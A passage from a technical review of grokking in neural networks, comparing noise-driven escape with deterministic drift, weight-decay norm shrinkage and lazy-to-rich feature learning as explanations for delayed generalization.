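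Wang and Jacot proved a general result of this kind in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023). They studied matrix completion, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. This is possible if the table has low rank, meaning that its entries are all built from a few patterns. When the network has more than two layers and is trained with weight decay, the loss has several local minima of different ranks.

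For each rank r, they defined a region around the minima of rank r or less. They proved that for small enough weight decay and learning rate, SGD never leaves this region after entering it. If r is at least 1, SGD also eventually enters the region from any starting point. The rank can therefore jump down but not back up.

The proof that SGD stays inside relies on the data changing a small singular value so slowly that weight decay shrinks it to zero. The proof for a jump down relies on a run of steps in which SGD happens to keep drawing known entries from the same r columns of the table. These draws don't maintain the other columns, so weight decay shrinks them toward zero.

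Ersoy and Wiesner report escapes from rank 1 to rank 2, which this theorem rules out. They list Wang and Jacot's paper in their references but don't discuss it. The theorem doesn't strictly cover their experiment, because it is about matrix completion and requires sufficiently small settings. But Wang and Jacot expect the result about staying inside to hold for ordinary squared error too, and the calculation for a above uses the settings of the trapping runs.

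The result is also evidence against an equilibrium picture of SGD. Thermal noise would allow jumps in both directions and favour states with lower loss. In Wang and Jacot's networks, the long-run outcome depends on rank instead of loss. After enough training, the network ends with rank 1 or less, even when it needs a higher rank to fit the data. The network may therefore hold a useful solution only for a limited time in the middle of training.

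Jumps to a lower rank resemble grokking more closely than jumps to a higher one. The experiments used a 2×2 table whose known entries were 1, 1 and a small number ε. The table would have rank 1 only if the missing entry was 1/ε. Gradient descent usually found a rank-2 solution that fitted the three known entries but gave the missing entry a small value, which amounts to fitting the training data without generalizing.

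For ε = 0.25, Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, and it jumped to rank 1 at around step 2,000. These values of λ and η were too large to fit the known entries well, so they copied the network at different times and finished training the copies with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02. Only the copies made after the jump got the missing entry right. In another experiment, with ε = 0.1, all five four-layer networks jumped in the first 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

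For a table of this size, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a jump is (1/2)^T per attempt, where T is of order 1/(λη). With the settings above, T is about 50, so the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵. The observed jump came much sooner than this bound suggests, so it probably took a different route from the one in the proof. Wang and Jacot acknowledge that waiting times can be extremely long. They also note that the proof requires sampling with replacement, whereas most training code uses each example once per epoch.

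### Escape when noise depends on the loss

The noise can also change the escape law when it doesn't vanish completely. For squared error near a minimum, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) found in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* that the noise covariance is roughly proportional to both the current loss and the curvature.

They handled this by rescaling time, so that the clock runs more slowly when the loss is small. On the new clock the noise no longer depends on the loss, and the network moves on a landscape given by the logarithm of the loss. The escape time then grows as

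$$\tau \propto \left(\frac{E_{\text{top}}}{E_{\min}}\right)^{\frac{B}{\eta h} + 1 - \frac{n}{2}}$$

E_min and E_top are the losses at the minimum and at the top of the barrier, h is the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape, and n is the number of strongly curved directions. The barrier's effect depends on the ratio of the two losses, not their difference. If B/(ηh) is 10 and we ignore the smaller terms in the exponent, climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 contributes a factor of about 1,000, but climbing from 0.10 to 0.11 contributes only 2.6, although both barriers are 0.01 high.

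The logarithm of τ is still linear in B/η. A straight Arrhenius plot therefore cannot show that the ordinary law holds, and its slope is ln(E_top/E_min)/h instead of a difference in loss. Ersoy and Wiesner cite this work and correctly note that the plot remains straight, but they still interpret the slope as a loss barrier.

On a memorization plateau E_min is close to zero, so the ratio is very large and escape is again unlikely. Escape is more plausible if many directions are strongly curved, because each one reduces the exponent. Mori and colleagues find that a minimum becomes unstable when n, the number of these directions, exceeds 2(B/(ηh) + 1), which is 22 when B/(ηh) is 10.

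Their formula doesn't help with the trapping experiment either. It requires noise in the direction of escape, but Mori and colleagues point out that SGD is effectively frozen along directions in which the data produce no curvature. At m = 0 in a network with three or more layers, the direction toward the missing feature is one of these.

### Metastable escape in transformers

Two papers from 2026 interpret grokking in transformers as escape from a metastable state, but neither varies the minibatch noise. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Yongzhong Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, always with batches of 512. The models grokked on four of the operations. He measured curvature as the difference between the weights after two minibatch steps taken in one order and in the reverse order. At a learning rate of 0.001, this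 difference began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization.

His learning-rate sweep is evidence against a fixed barrier. As the learning rate rose 333-fold, from 0.00003 to 0.01, the average time to generalize fell about 680-fold, from about 136,000 steps to about 200. This is close to the 1/η scaling of drift. With a fixed barrier, if ΔE/T had been only 0.1 at the highest learning rate, it would have been 33 at the lowest, and the exponential would have lengthened the delay by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. The observed delay grew only about twice as much as 1/η scaling predicts. The comparison is rough at the highest learning rates, where memorization and generalization overlap.

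The times also varied too little between seeds to be explained by a single random escape. At a learning rate of 0.001, the three runs for addition generalized between steps 2,500 and 3,100, and the other three operations had similarly narrow ranges. If the times had been exponentially distributed with the observed means, the chance of such narrow ranges for all four operations would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

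Xu also tried to trigger generalization directly. From step 500, he repeatedly pushed the weights, either along directions identified with his curvature measure or in random directions. The pushes were 50 to 500 times the size of a gradient step, but all 27 runs generalized at around step 3,200, the same time as undisturbed runs. This gives no sign that stronger noise would help, though it does not exclude every kind of noise-driven escape, because random pushes in 290,000 dimensions could easily miss a narrow exit.

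When Xu instead confined the gradient to 16 directions that the weights had followed earlier in training, none of 12 runs generalized. Confining it to 16 random directions had the same effect. Partially confining it to the earlier directions delayed generalization, while partially confining it to random ones made almost no difference. Generalization therefore seems to depend on sustained movement outside the earlier directions, which either a smooth drift or an escape could produce.

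*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) uses "metastable" for a state with no barrier. Yang fitted a simple clustering model to the hidden activations of a one-layer transformer during training on addition modulo 97. The state in which all the clusters coincide became unstable after about 37 steps, but the network did not generalize until about step 8,900. Yang concludes that the network spends the plateau near a saddle, a point with at least one downhill path away from it, and that weight decay determines how long it stays there.

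Yang calculated the instability of the clustering model, which did not influence the network's training, so the result doesn't show that the network's own weights were near a saddle. Networks without weight decay passed the same threshold but did not generalize within 50,000 steps. That limit was too short to rule out later generalization, because networks with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps to generalize.

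Yang found that a power law described the effect of weight decay on the delay much better than an exponential he calls the Kramers form. The exponential was a function of weight decay strength, so this comparison does not test the Arrhenius dependence on noise. His training method is more informative because every step used the full training set, so all the networks that generalized did so without minibatch noise.

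## Grokking without noise: full-batch gradient descent

Several networks, including Yang's, have grokked without minibatches. In full-batch training, the starting weights, the data and the optimizer's settings determine the entire run. If a network still groks, something other than minibatch noise moved it off the plateau.

### Full-batch runs on modular addition

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, using 49% of the 9,409 possible pairs as training data. The hidden neurons squared their input. He used squared error and plain gradient descent, without momentum and without weight decay or any other regularization. The network still fitted its training set first and generalized much later.

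The training loss fell almost steadily throughout. A network must climb a loss barrier to cross it (though a large step could in principle jump over a narrow one), so a run whose loss never rises has followed a downhill path from memorizing to generalizing. The loss could still fall on the plateau because an answer counts as right once the correct output is the largest, which happens well before the squared error reaches zero.

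The test loss peaked just before generalization began, and the weights started to grow at that point, so generalization in this network did not depend on the weights shrinking first. Gromov proposes that the network can eventually reduce the training loss further only by learning the right features. This remains a conjecture. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out that he wrote down weights that solve the task but did not analyse how training reaches them.

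In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues followed a transformer's internal changes during the plateau. They trained it on 30% of the sums modulo 113, using full-batch AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The trained network added numbers by combining waves of five frequencies. To measure how much the network relied on these frequencies, they removed them from its outputs and recalculated the training loss, calling the result the excluded loss.

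| Phase | Epochs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, test loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and the weights shrink, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink faster |

The rise in excluded loss means that the network relied more and more on the general method for about 8,000 epochs before its test loss improved. A network trapped in a well would show fluctuations but no such trend.

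This measure depends on knowing the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures after training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Gromov avoided this problem by splitting each neuron's incoming weights into frequencies and calculating how concentrated they were, without choosing the frequencies in advance. In a run with AdamW, the concentration rose slowly from the start of training and faster around the time of grokking.

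Nanda and colleagues also found that all five random seeds memorized the data by about epoch 1,400 but generalized at different times. They report that networks with a weight decay of 1 took 5,000 to 10,000 epochs to grok. Delays can therefore differ by a factor of two without sampling noise, so a moderate spread across minibatch runs is not evidence that sampling noise caused it.

### Slow drift along the surface of solutions

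Boursier and colleagues proved that weight decay can produce a long delay without any noise. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. If F is the training loss, the weights follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w$$

The theorem assumes that F is smooth and that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. It also assumes that the minima they reach form a smooth surface, and that the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction leading off that surface.

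In the limit of small weight decay λ, the weights first follow the path they would have taken without weight decay, to a point on the surface of minima. They then move along the surface in the direction that reduces ‖w‖² fastest, over times of order 1/λ. This second phase begins at a time of order ln(1/λ).

This happens because weight decay always pulls the weights toward zero. Part of this pull points off the surface, and a tiny displacement up the valley wall creates enough gradient to cancel it. The rest points along the surface. Nothing opposes it there because the loss is flat, so the weights drift at a speed proportional to λ.

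A model with two weights shows both phases. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the true rule is y = x₁, and the only training example is x = (1, 0) with the answer 1. The training loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², so every point on the line w₁ = 1 is a minimum and the data leave w₂ undetermined. If the weights start at (0, 3), then

$$w_1(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-(1+\lambda)t}}{1+\lambda}, \qquad w_2(t) = 3e^{-\lambda t}$$

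If λ is 0.001 and an answer counts as right when it is within 0.1 of the truth, the model gets the training example right at t ≈ 2.3. For the test input (1, 1), the correct answer is 1, but the model's answer starts at 3 and rises to almost 4 as w₁ fits the data. It comes within 0.1 of the truth only at t ≈ 3,400, when w₂ has shrunk to about 0.1. Halving λ would double the time needed to get the test input right but barely affect the time needed to fit the training example.

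The drift helps here only because the true value of w₂ is zero. If the rule were y = x₁ + 3x₂, the same drift would turn a correct model into a wrong one. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't imply any improvement on test data. They rely on the observation that networks with smaller weights often generalize better.

They illustrated this by filling in a 20 × 20 table of rank 3 from half its entries, with λ = 0.001. The model was a product of two matrices, of rank up to 10. It fitted the known entries quickly, with all ten patterns in use by t ≈ 1. Seven of the ten began to fade around t = 100, and the model matched the true table by t ≈ 10,000. The theorem's timescale of 1/λ, 1,000 here, therefore gives only a rough idea of when the drift starts and ends.

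The theorem also does not show that the weights reach the generalizing solution in this example. The minima no longer form a smooth surface at low-rank tables, and Boursier and colleagues leave open whether the weights converge there. The theorem does not cover classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly under the usual classification loss, such as the transformer trained on sums modulo 113, because without weight decay their weights grow forever.

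### Early and late biases

An optimizer's implicit bias is its tendency to find one kind of solution over another when many fit the training data. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that grokking occurs in several settings where this bias changes during training. With large starting weights and small weight decay, training first favours solutions that overfit, and weight decay later moves the network toward ones that generalize.

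This delay grows only logarithmically with the size of the starting weights. With λ = 0.001, weight decay alone takes about 4,600 units of time to shrink weights that start 100 times too large. Starting with weights another 100 times larger would only double that time.

These proofs rely on more restrictive assumptions than the drift theorem, including very large starting weights and an architecture in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. According to Boursier and colleagues, the proofs show that the network approaches a candidate for the smallest-norm solution at some time during training, but not that it stays there.

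Lyu and colleagues also discuss biases that act late in training and don't require weight decay. Training can keep widening a classifier's margin between right and wrong answers relative to the size of its weights, or it can move toward flatter minima. They caution that the change these biases produce may be less sharp.

### Linear models with no memorizing solution

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) showed in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* that a delay doesn't require a second solution. They trained a linear student with 1,000 inputs to reproduce a linear teacher from random Gaussian examples, using full-batch gradient descent with no weight decay. They counted an answer as right if its squared error was below a threshold.

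Let r be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. If r is below 1, only the teacher's own weights fit the data perfectly, so no memorizing solution exists. But a random sample varies more in some directions than in others. Along a direction where the training inputs have variance k, the student's error shrinks as e^(−2ηkt), where t is the number of steps. The training loss weights the squared error in each direction by k, while the test loss weights all directions equally. When k is small, the error therefore shrinks slowly and adds little to the training loss, but it counts fully in the test loss.

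For large samples, k ranges from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)². At r = 0.9 this is from about 0.003 to 3.8. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001, their expressions for the two losses put 95% training accuracy at roughly step 2,400 and 95% test accuracy at roughly step 23,000. As the threshold becomes very small, the delay approaches

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\sqrt r)\big)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt r)^2}$$

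This grows about 80-fold between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 and becomes infinite at r = 1. Miller and colleagues likewise widened the gap between training and test accuracy by adding irrelevant input dimensions.

When r is above 1, some directions have no variance in the training data, and gradient descent never corrects the errors there. Weight decay would remove only about half of the remaining squared error, because it would shrink the student's weights in those directions to zero, while the teacher's weights there are not zero.

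Levi and colleagues call grokking in this model "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". The training and test losses both decrease smoothly, and nothing special happens to the student when the test loss passes the threshold. This explanation doesn't extend to Gromov's network, because its test loss rose to a peak before the network generalized, whereas the test loss in the linear model can only fall.

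These two experiments used squared error and no weight decay, so they conflict with a remark by Boursier and colleagues that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The remark may still hold if the plateau starts only when the training loss reaches zero, since the gradient is then zero and only weight decay can move the weights. In both experiments, the models met the accuracy criterion while some training loss remained, and that loss kept the weights moving.

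### Irregular motion in full-batch training

A defender of activated escape can reply that full-batch training is deterministic but not always smooth. Large or erratic steps could carry a network over a barrier much as minibatch noise would. The main possible sources of such steps are instabilities in Adam, oscillation caused by large step sizes, and rounding error.

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) found that adaptive optimizers such as Adam can alternate between stable and unstable training late in a run, while the norm of the last layer's weights cycles in step. Adam rescales gradients, so it can take large steps even when they are tiny. A small constant ε in the rescaling limits this effect. According to Gromov's summary, adjusting ε switches both these slingshot cycles and grokking on and off.

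Slingshots are the most plausible replacement for minibatch noise. Thilak and Littwin report that without explicit regularization, the grokking that Power and colleagues described occurred almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. Slingshots could therefore help explain Power and colleagues' division run, which had no weight decay. But this link doesn't show that slingshots carry the network over a barrier. They could instead speed up generalization in another way, for example by restoring large gradients after the loss has become small.

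Adam's instabilities are not necessary for grokking, since Gromov's network grokked with plain gradient descent. An explanation based on them also fits poorly with the steady internal progress that Nanda and colleagues observed in a one-layer transformer, although they found that slingshots complicated their two-layer runs.

Large steps can cause oscillation in plain gradient descent too. With learning rate η, each step along a direction of curvature k multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηk. If k is greater than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time. At η = 0.001, this requires a curvature above 2,000. An oscillating network could leave a narrow valley without any randomness.

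Yet grokking also occurs in models where such oscillation is impossible. Levi and colleagues and Boursier and colleagues both derived their delays for infinitely small steps. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes another solvable model that groks without slingshots, oscillations, regularization or effects of numerical precision.

The evidence is less direct in transformers. Chan and colleagues measured nearly straight paths on the plateau, which are hard to reconcile with bouncing between valley walls. Their slightly perturbed copies also stayed close together, whereas motion chaotic enough to act as noise should have driven them apart.

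Rounding error is a much weaker candidate. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes a weight of size 1 by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per step. If these errors were random, they would correspond to a temperature of roughly 10⁻¹² at a learning rate of 0.001, which is only enough to cross barriers of around 10⁻¹¹.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding error prevents grokking. The softmax function turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If the correct answer's score is 17 above the second-highest and the other scores are much lower, the second-highest score's exponential is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ times the correct answer's, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it away when adding up the total. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that would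 raise the correct score disappears. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

Higher precision postponed the collapse and allowed networks to generalize. If rounding noise were driving escape, greater precision should have made grokking harder. StableMax, a replacement for softmax that avoids the collapse, also let transformers and simpler networks grok common tasks without regularization. The weight norm did not show the usual rapid fall during generalization, so this is another case that shrinking weights cannot explain.

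Softmax collapse also makes negative results harder to interpret. A network without weight decay may fail to generalize because rounding errors have removed the gradient, even if a path of decreasing loss exists. So although Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, that result alone doesn't establish that regularization is necessary.

### When drift and escape compete

Grokking occurs under full-batch gradient descent, so it does not require minibatch noise. When minibatch noise is present, drift, escape or both could set the delay, because they can operate in the same network.

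Suppose drift alone would make a network generalize after 10,000 steps, while minibatch noise gives it a constant chance per step of escaping the plateau earlier, with an average wait of 1,000 steps. Only about one network in 22,000 would still be on the plateau at step 10,000, so noise would almost always set the delay, even though the network would also grok without it. If the average wait were 100,000 steps instead, noise would act first in only about 10% of runs.

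## The shift from lazy to rich learning

Full-batch runs show that grokking doesn't need minibatch noise, but they don't explain why generalization is delayed. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the delay occurs because the network's internal features change late. In the initial lazy regime, the network fits its training data by recombining the features it started with. It generalizes in the later rich regime, once training has reshaped those features to suit the task.

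### The neural tangent kernel

A training step on one example also changes the network's output on other inputs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures by how much:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x')$$

Here f(x) is the output on input x, and the gradients are with respect to the weights. If K is 0.5 and the output on x is too low by 1, a gradient step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the output on x′ by about 0.05.

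In lazy training, these gradients barely change, so K stays close to its starting value. The network then acts like kernel regression, a method that predicts the output for a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs, with K as the measure of similarity. In rich training, K changes as the network learns.

Modular addition shows how a fixed kernel can fail. In a wide two-layer network with random starting weights and each number encoded as a separate symbol, the kernel K depends only on how many numbers two pairs share. The other pairs most similar to (3, 5) therefore share one number with it, such as (3, 9) and (20, 5), and none of them has the same sum. This kernel can memorize the training pairs, but it tends to predict wrong answers on new ones.

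### Output scale and laziness

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and one multiplies it by a large enough constant α. A model with one weight shows why. Let its output be α(w² − 1), starting at w = 1, and let the only training answer be 1. The model fits when

$$w = \sqrt{1 + 1/\alpha}$$

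With α = 1, the weight has to move from 1 to 1.414, which doubles K = 4α²w². With α = 100, it has to move only to 1.005, and K rises by 1%. Both models fit equally well. Chizat and colleagues prove that, in general, the weights move a distance of order 1/α.

The output changes at a speed proportional to K, and so to α². Kumar and colleagues therefore divide the learning rate by α², which makes the early fit equally fast at every scale. The weights then move at a speed proportional to 1/α, so the features change more slowly when α is larger.

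### Polynomial regression without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues looked for the simplest network that groks in this way. Each input x is a list of D random Gaussian numbers, and the target is ½(β·x)², where β is a hidden direction. Each neuron computes a weighted sum h of the inputs and outputs h + (ε/2)h². The network averages these outputs and multiplies the result by α. They trained only the input weights, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay.

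The starting kernel is x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)², which strongly favours linear functions. With D = 100 and ε = 1, a network with this kernel learns a linear function 50 times as fast as a typical quadratic one. The target has no linear part, so the network's early linear fit is pure overfitting. A network that kept this kernel would need on the order of D² examples to generalize, but one that changes its features can generalize from a number closer to D. Kumar and colleagues expected grokking between these two sample sizes.

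With 50 examples, the network fitted the data but never generalized. With 120 examples, the test loss rose while the linear part grew. It then fell as the weights aligned with β, starting around epochs 1,000 to 2,000. With 500 examples, training and test loss fell together.

The delay grew with α and disappeared when α was small. It was also longer when ε was small, which means that the starting kernel was poorly aligned with the target. Yet these poorly aligned networks reached a lower final test loss, because they had to change their features more. In a separate test, adding a small part of the solution to the starting weights removed the early rise in test loss.

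Poor alignment between the kernel and the training answers lengthens the delay, but it can also end the lazy regime. Suppose the answers form a vector of length 1 along a direction in which the unscaled kernel has strength k. A lazy network has to move its weights by 1/(α√k) to fit them. With α = 100, this distance is 0.01 for k = 1 but 1 for k = 0.0001, and the larger move may be too far for the features to stay fixed. The network also fits the answers 10,000 times more slowly when k = 0.0001 than when k = 1, so the features change late.

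This mechanism only works for a limited range of α. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the model has enough parameters to fit any set of training answers, and α is large enough, the training loss falls to zero while the weights stay within a distance of order 1/α of their initial values. The gradient is then zero and the features never change. Without weight decay, α must therefore be large enough to delay the change in features but small enough for the change to happen before the training error reaches zero. Kumar and colleagues do not derive how long the delay should be.

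### Evidence from other networks

Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on 90% of the sums modulo 23, again with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm increased, as in the polynomial task and Gromov's experiment. Varma and colleagues' efficiency account concerns the norms that two solutions need to produce the same outputs, so an increase in norm during training is only weak evidence against it.

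One explanation for the known effect of large starting weights is that they make training lazy. In a two-layer network, multiplying the starting weights by σ had about the same effect as multiplying the output by σ². On images of digits, lowering the output scale α removed the delay in generalization without changing the starting weights. *Position* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as a symptom of poor initialization, avoidable by shrinking the starting weights or the output, or by enlarging the targets. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight norm as unclear.

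In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, weight decay and the output scale α had opposite effects on the delay. The delay was long with α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime because it shrinks all the weights regardless of which features they support.

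But this transformer was probably not lazy for long, since its loss quickly diverged from that of a linearized copy (one with fixed features). Kumar and colleagues conclude that the lazy-to-rich shift is "sufficient but not necessary" for delayed generalization. In a classifier, α also changes how large the weights must be for confident answers, so its effect on the delay doesn't by itself show that the network was lazy.

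*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) assumes that rich features have already formed by the time the network memorizes its data. It models the delay before generalization as a further change in the direction of the weights, and describes this as compatible with the lazy-to-rich account. The two are compatible only in a limited sense, because a shift to rich learning that finishes before the delay begins cannot explain why the delay ends.

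Weight decay can also make a network less lazy during a single training run. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, the weights start larger than usual by a factor s, and weight decay of strength λ gradually shrinks them. Their direction hardly changes at first, so the network behaves like a fixed kernel until around t = (ln s)/λ, when this behavior ends abruptly. Whether the shift improves generalization depends on the task, because the paper also constructs the reverse case, "misgrokking", in which the kernel solution generalizes and the later one does not, so test accuracy collapses late in training.

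### Tian's stages of feature learning

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derives what pushes the features to change in a two-layer network with squared error. He divides training into three stages:

1. The output layer fits the data using the hidden layer's random features, which barely change.
2. Each hidden neuron learns a feature independently of the others.
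3. The neurons interact. Those with similar features push each other apart, and the gradient shifts toward features that are still missing.

The first stage produces the signal for the second. The hidden layer learns only from the error that the output layer leaves behind, and weight decay keeps that error above zero. Once the output layer has settled, the gradient G that reaches the hidden layer is approximately

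$$G \approx \frac{\lambda}{(c_1K+\lambda)(c_2n+\lambda)}\;YY^{\top}F$$

Here K is the number of hidden neurons (not the kernel), n is the number of training examples, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. F contains the hidden activations and Y the correct answers, both with their averages subtracted. For small λ, G is proportional to λ, so weight decay acts as the learning rate of the second stage, and halving it halves the initial speed of feature learning. A very wide network receives almost no signal and stays lazy.

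Tian tested this on addition modulo 71, training a network with 2,048 hidden neurons on 40% of the pairs. With a weight decay of 0.0002, the output weights changed first, then the hidden weights, and the network grokked. Without weight decay, it did not grok. Tian still considers weight decay sufficient but not necessary for grokking, because the hidden layer also receives a useful gradient before the output layer has fitted the data. This early gradient could explain why Gromov's network and Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without weight decay.

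He also cites Kumar and colleagues as finding that a larger output scale speeds up grokking, but they found the opposite. His own calculation leaves out their α² reduction in the learning rate, and including it would reverse the effect he derives.

In the second stage, each neuron climbs an energy function that measures how strongly its activation correlates with the correct answers. For modular addition with squared activations and the full table, all the peaks are waves of a single frequency. Tian's main scaling result is that about M log M randomly chosen examples are enough to preserve these peaks, where M is the modulus. The required fraction of the table therefore falls as (log M)/M, which is a factor of 3.4 between M = 53 and M = 251. The boundary in his experiments followed this curve closely, but Bi and colleagues found no significant shift in the boundary for their transformers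 over the same range.

The theorem guarantees that the generalizing peaks exist, but not that training reaches them. It relies on the task's group structure, and the proof that the features can reproduce every answer uses complex-valued weights. Tian does not derive how long the network takes to move from one stage to the next, so the theory explains what controls the speed of feature learning but does not predict a grokking delay.

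### Lazy and rich as equilibrium phases

Both accounts are forms of deterministic drift, because the features change under the average gradient, with or without weight decay, and neither account uses a barrier, a temperature or noise. Boursier and colleagues also describe their norm-reducing drift as a lazy-to-rich transition. Lazy and rich phases could still exist at equilibrium, but they would concern the final state at different settings.

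Maps of trained networks suggest that the boundary between lazy and rich learning is gradual. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) places it at an output scale of order 1/√h, where h is the network's width, so a network four times as wide becomes lazy at about half the scale. *Perspective* (2020) measures laziness by how much the NTK changes during training and calls the boundary a crossover. It reserves the term "transition" for a different line on its map, where the training loss first reaches zero.

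Strictly, a lazy network cannot be at equilibrium, since it still depends on its initial features. The closest equilibrium equivalent is a phase whose predictions match those of a fixed kernel. *Lecture notes* (2026) describes how Bayesian networks can suddenly specialize as the number of training examples grows, as in Rubin and colleagues' mixed phase. But the neurons in their model already respond more strongly to the teacher's direction before that phase begins, so the transition is from weak to strong feature learning rather than from lazy to rich learning.

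### Testing for a barrier between them

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) examines the curvature of the loss at the point where early overfitting ends. In its main example, full-batch gradient descent trains a single neuron on the target z², where z is the projection of the input onto a hidden direction. Because z and −z give the same target value, the neuron learns almost nothing about this direction in the early steps. It overfits until the gradient becomes small.

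The next phase depends on the number of examples per input dimension. Above a threshold of about 6.0, the neuron is near a saddle, where the loss curves downward in a direction that overlaps with the hidden direction. Below the threshold, no such direction exists. With 5,000 input dimensions, the overlap typically starts at about 0.014 and has to grow about 70-fold to approach 1. Exponential growth from such a small value looks like a plateau followed by a sudden change, even though there is no barrier in the loss.

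In a run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the test loss stayed near its starting value and then fell as the overlap rose. The run resembles grokking only in the gap between training and test loss, because the single neuron never memorized its 87,500 examples and both losses ended near 0.6. The delay lengthens as the amount of data decreases toward the threshold. Montanari and Wang proved the change in curvature for any fixed number of steps in the limit of large dimension, but the link between that change and later learning rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

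Evidence of a barrier would start with a plateau where the loss curves upward in every direction, except along symmetries that leave the outputs unchanged. Network depth offers another test, because Ersoy and Wiesner predict higher barriers and longer delays in deeper networks. In the *Dichotomy* theory, the exit time (ln s)/λ doesn't depend on depth, at least for very large starting weights.

Tian's experiments suggest a barrier in a different place, between generalizing and memorizing features. On addition modulo 127 with 20% of the pairs, training with Adam produced generalizing features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorizing features with higher energy at 0.005. Tian's explanation is that small steps keep the neurons within the basin of a generalizing peak. Crossing such a barrier would make generalization worse.

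A full-batch run that stays lazy forever would not prove that an energy barrier exists, because the gradient may have vanished on a flat surface of solutions. Adding constant-strength noise at several temperatures T could distinguish the two cases, because the time to leave the lazy region would depend exponentially on 1/T only if there were a barrier.

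## How the delay scales with weight decay, learning rate and noise

The older weight-norm account, unlike the lazy-to-rich theories, leads to a formula for the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues compared a network's losses at different weight norms. Training loss was low at any sufficiently large norm, but test loss was low only in a moderate range, which they call the Goldilocks zone. If a network memorizes its data with large weights, weight decay has to shrink them into that range before the network generalizes.

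This is a form of deterministic drift, so the delay should depend simply on the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. Several studies from 2026 measured that dependence, but their exponents differ by up to a factor of three, mostly because they measured different things.

### The delay law

On the memorization plateau the loss gradient is close to zero, so each step of plain SGD multiplies every weight by about 1 − ηλ. The squared norm V = ‖w‖² then shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ. If t counts the steps since memorization, this gives

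$$V(t) = V_{\text{mem}}\,e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$$

If the network generalizes when V reaches a threshold V*, the delay is

$$\Delta t = \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V^*}$$

For example, suppose a network memorizes at V = 3,900 and generalizes at V = 300, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.56, so the delay is about 1,280 steps. Halving η or λ would double it. Starting with weights ten times as large would add only about 2,300 steps. The batch size doesn't appear in the formula.

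The formula assumes that the loss gradient does not counteract the shrinking of the norm. The gradient does counteract it during the slow drift that Boursier and colleagues describe, so the norm should shrink somewhat more slowly there than the formula predicts.

### Networks whose norm shrinks freely

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on one-layer transformers. Most of the networks learned addition modulo 97 from half of the addition table, using AdamW and batches of 512. With learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1, ten networks had an average delay of 1,000 steps, and the law predicted about 1,250 from their norms.

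They fitted a rate of 0.0014 per step to the shrinking of the squared norm. Weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at 2ηλ, or 0.002, so the observed shrinking was about 30% slower, as one would expect if the gradient resists it. They describe the shrinking as 41% faster than weight decay alone because they compared their fitted rate with ηλ, or 0.001, which is the rate for the norm itself.

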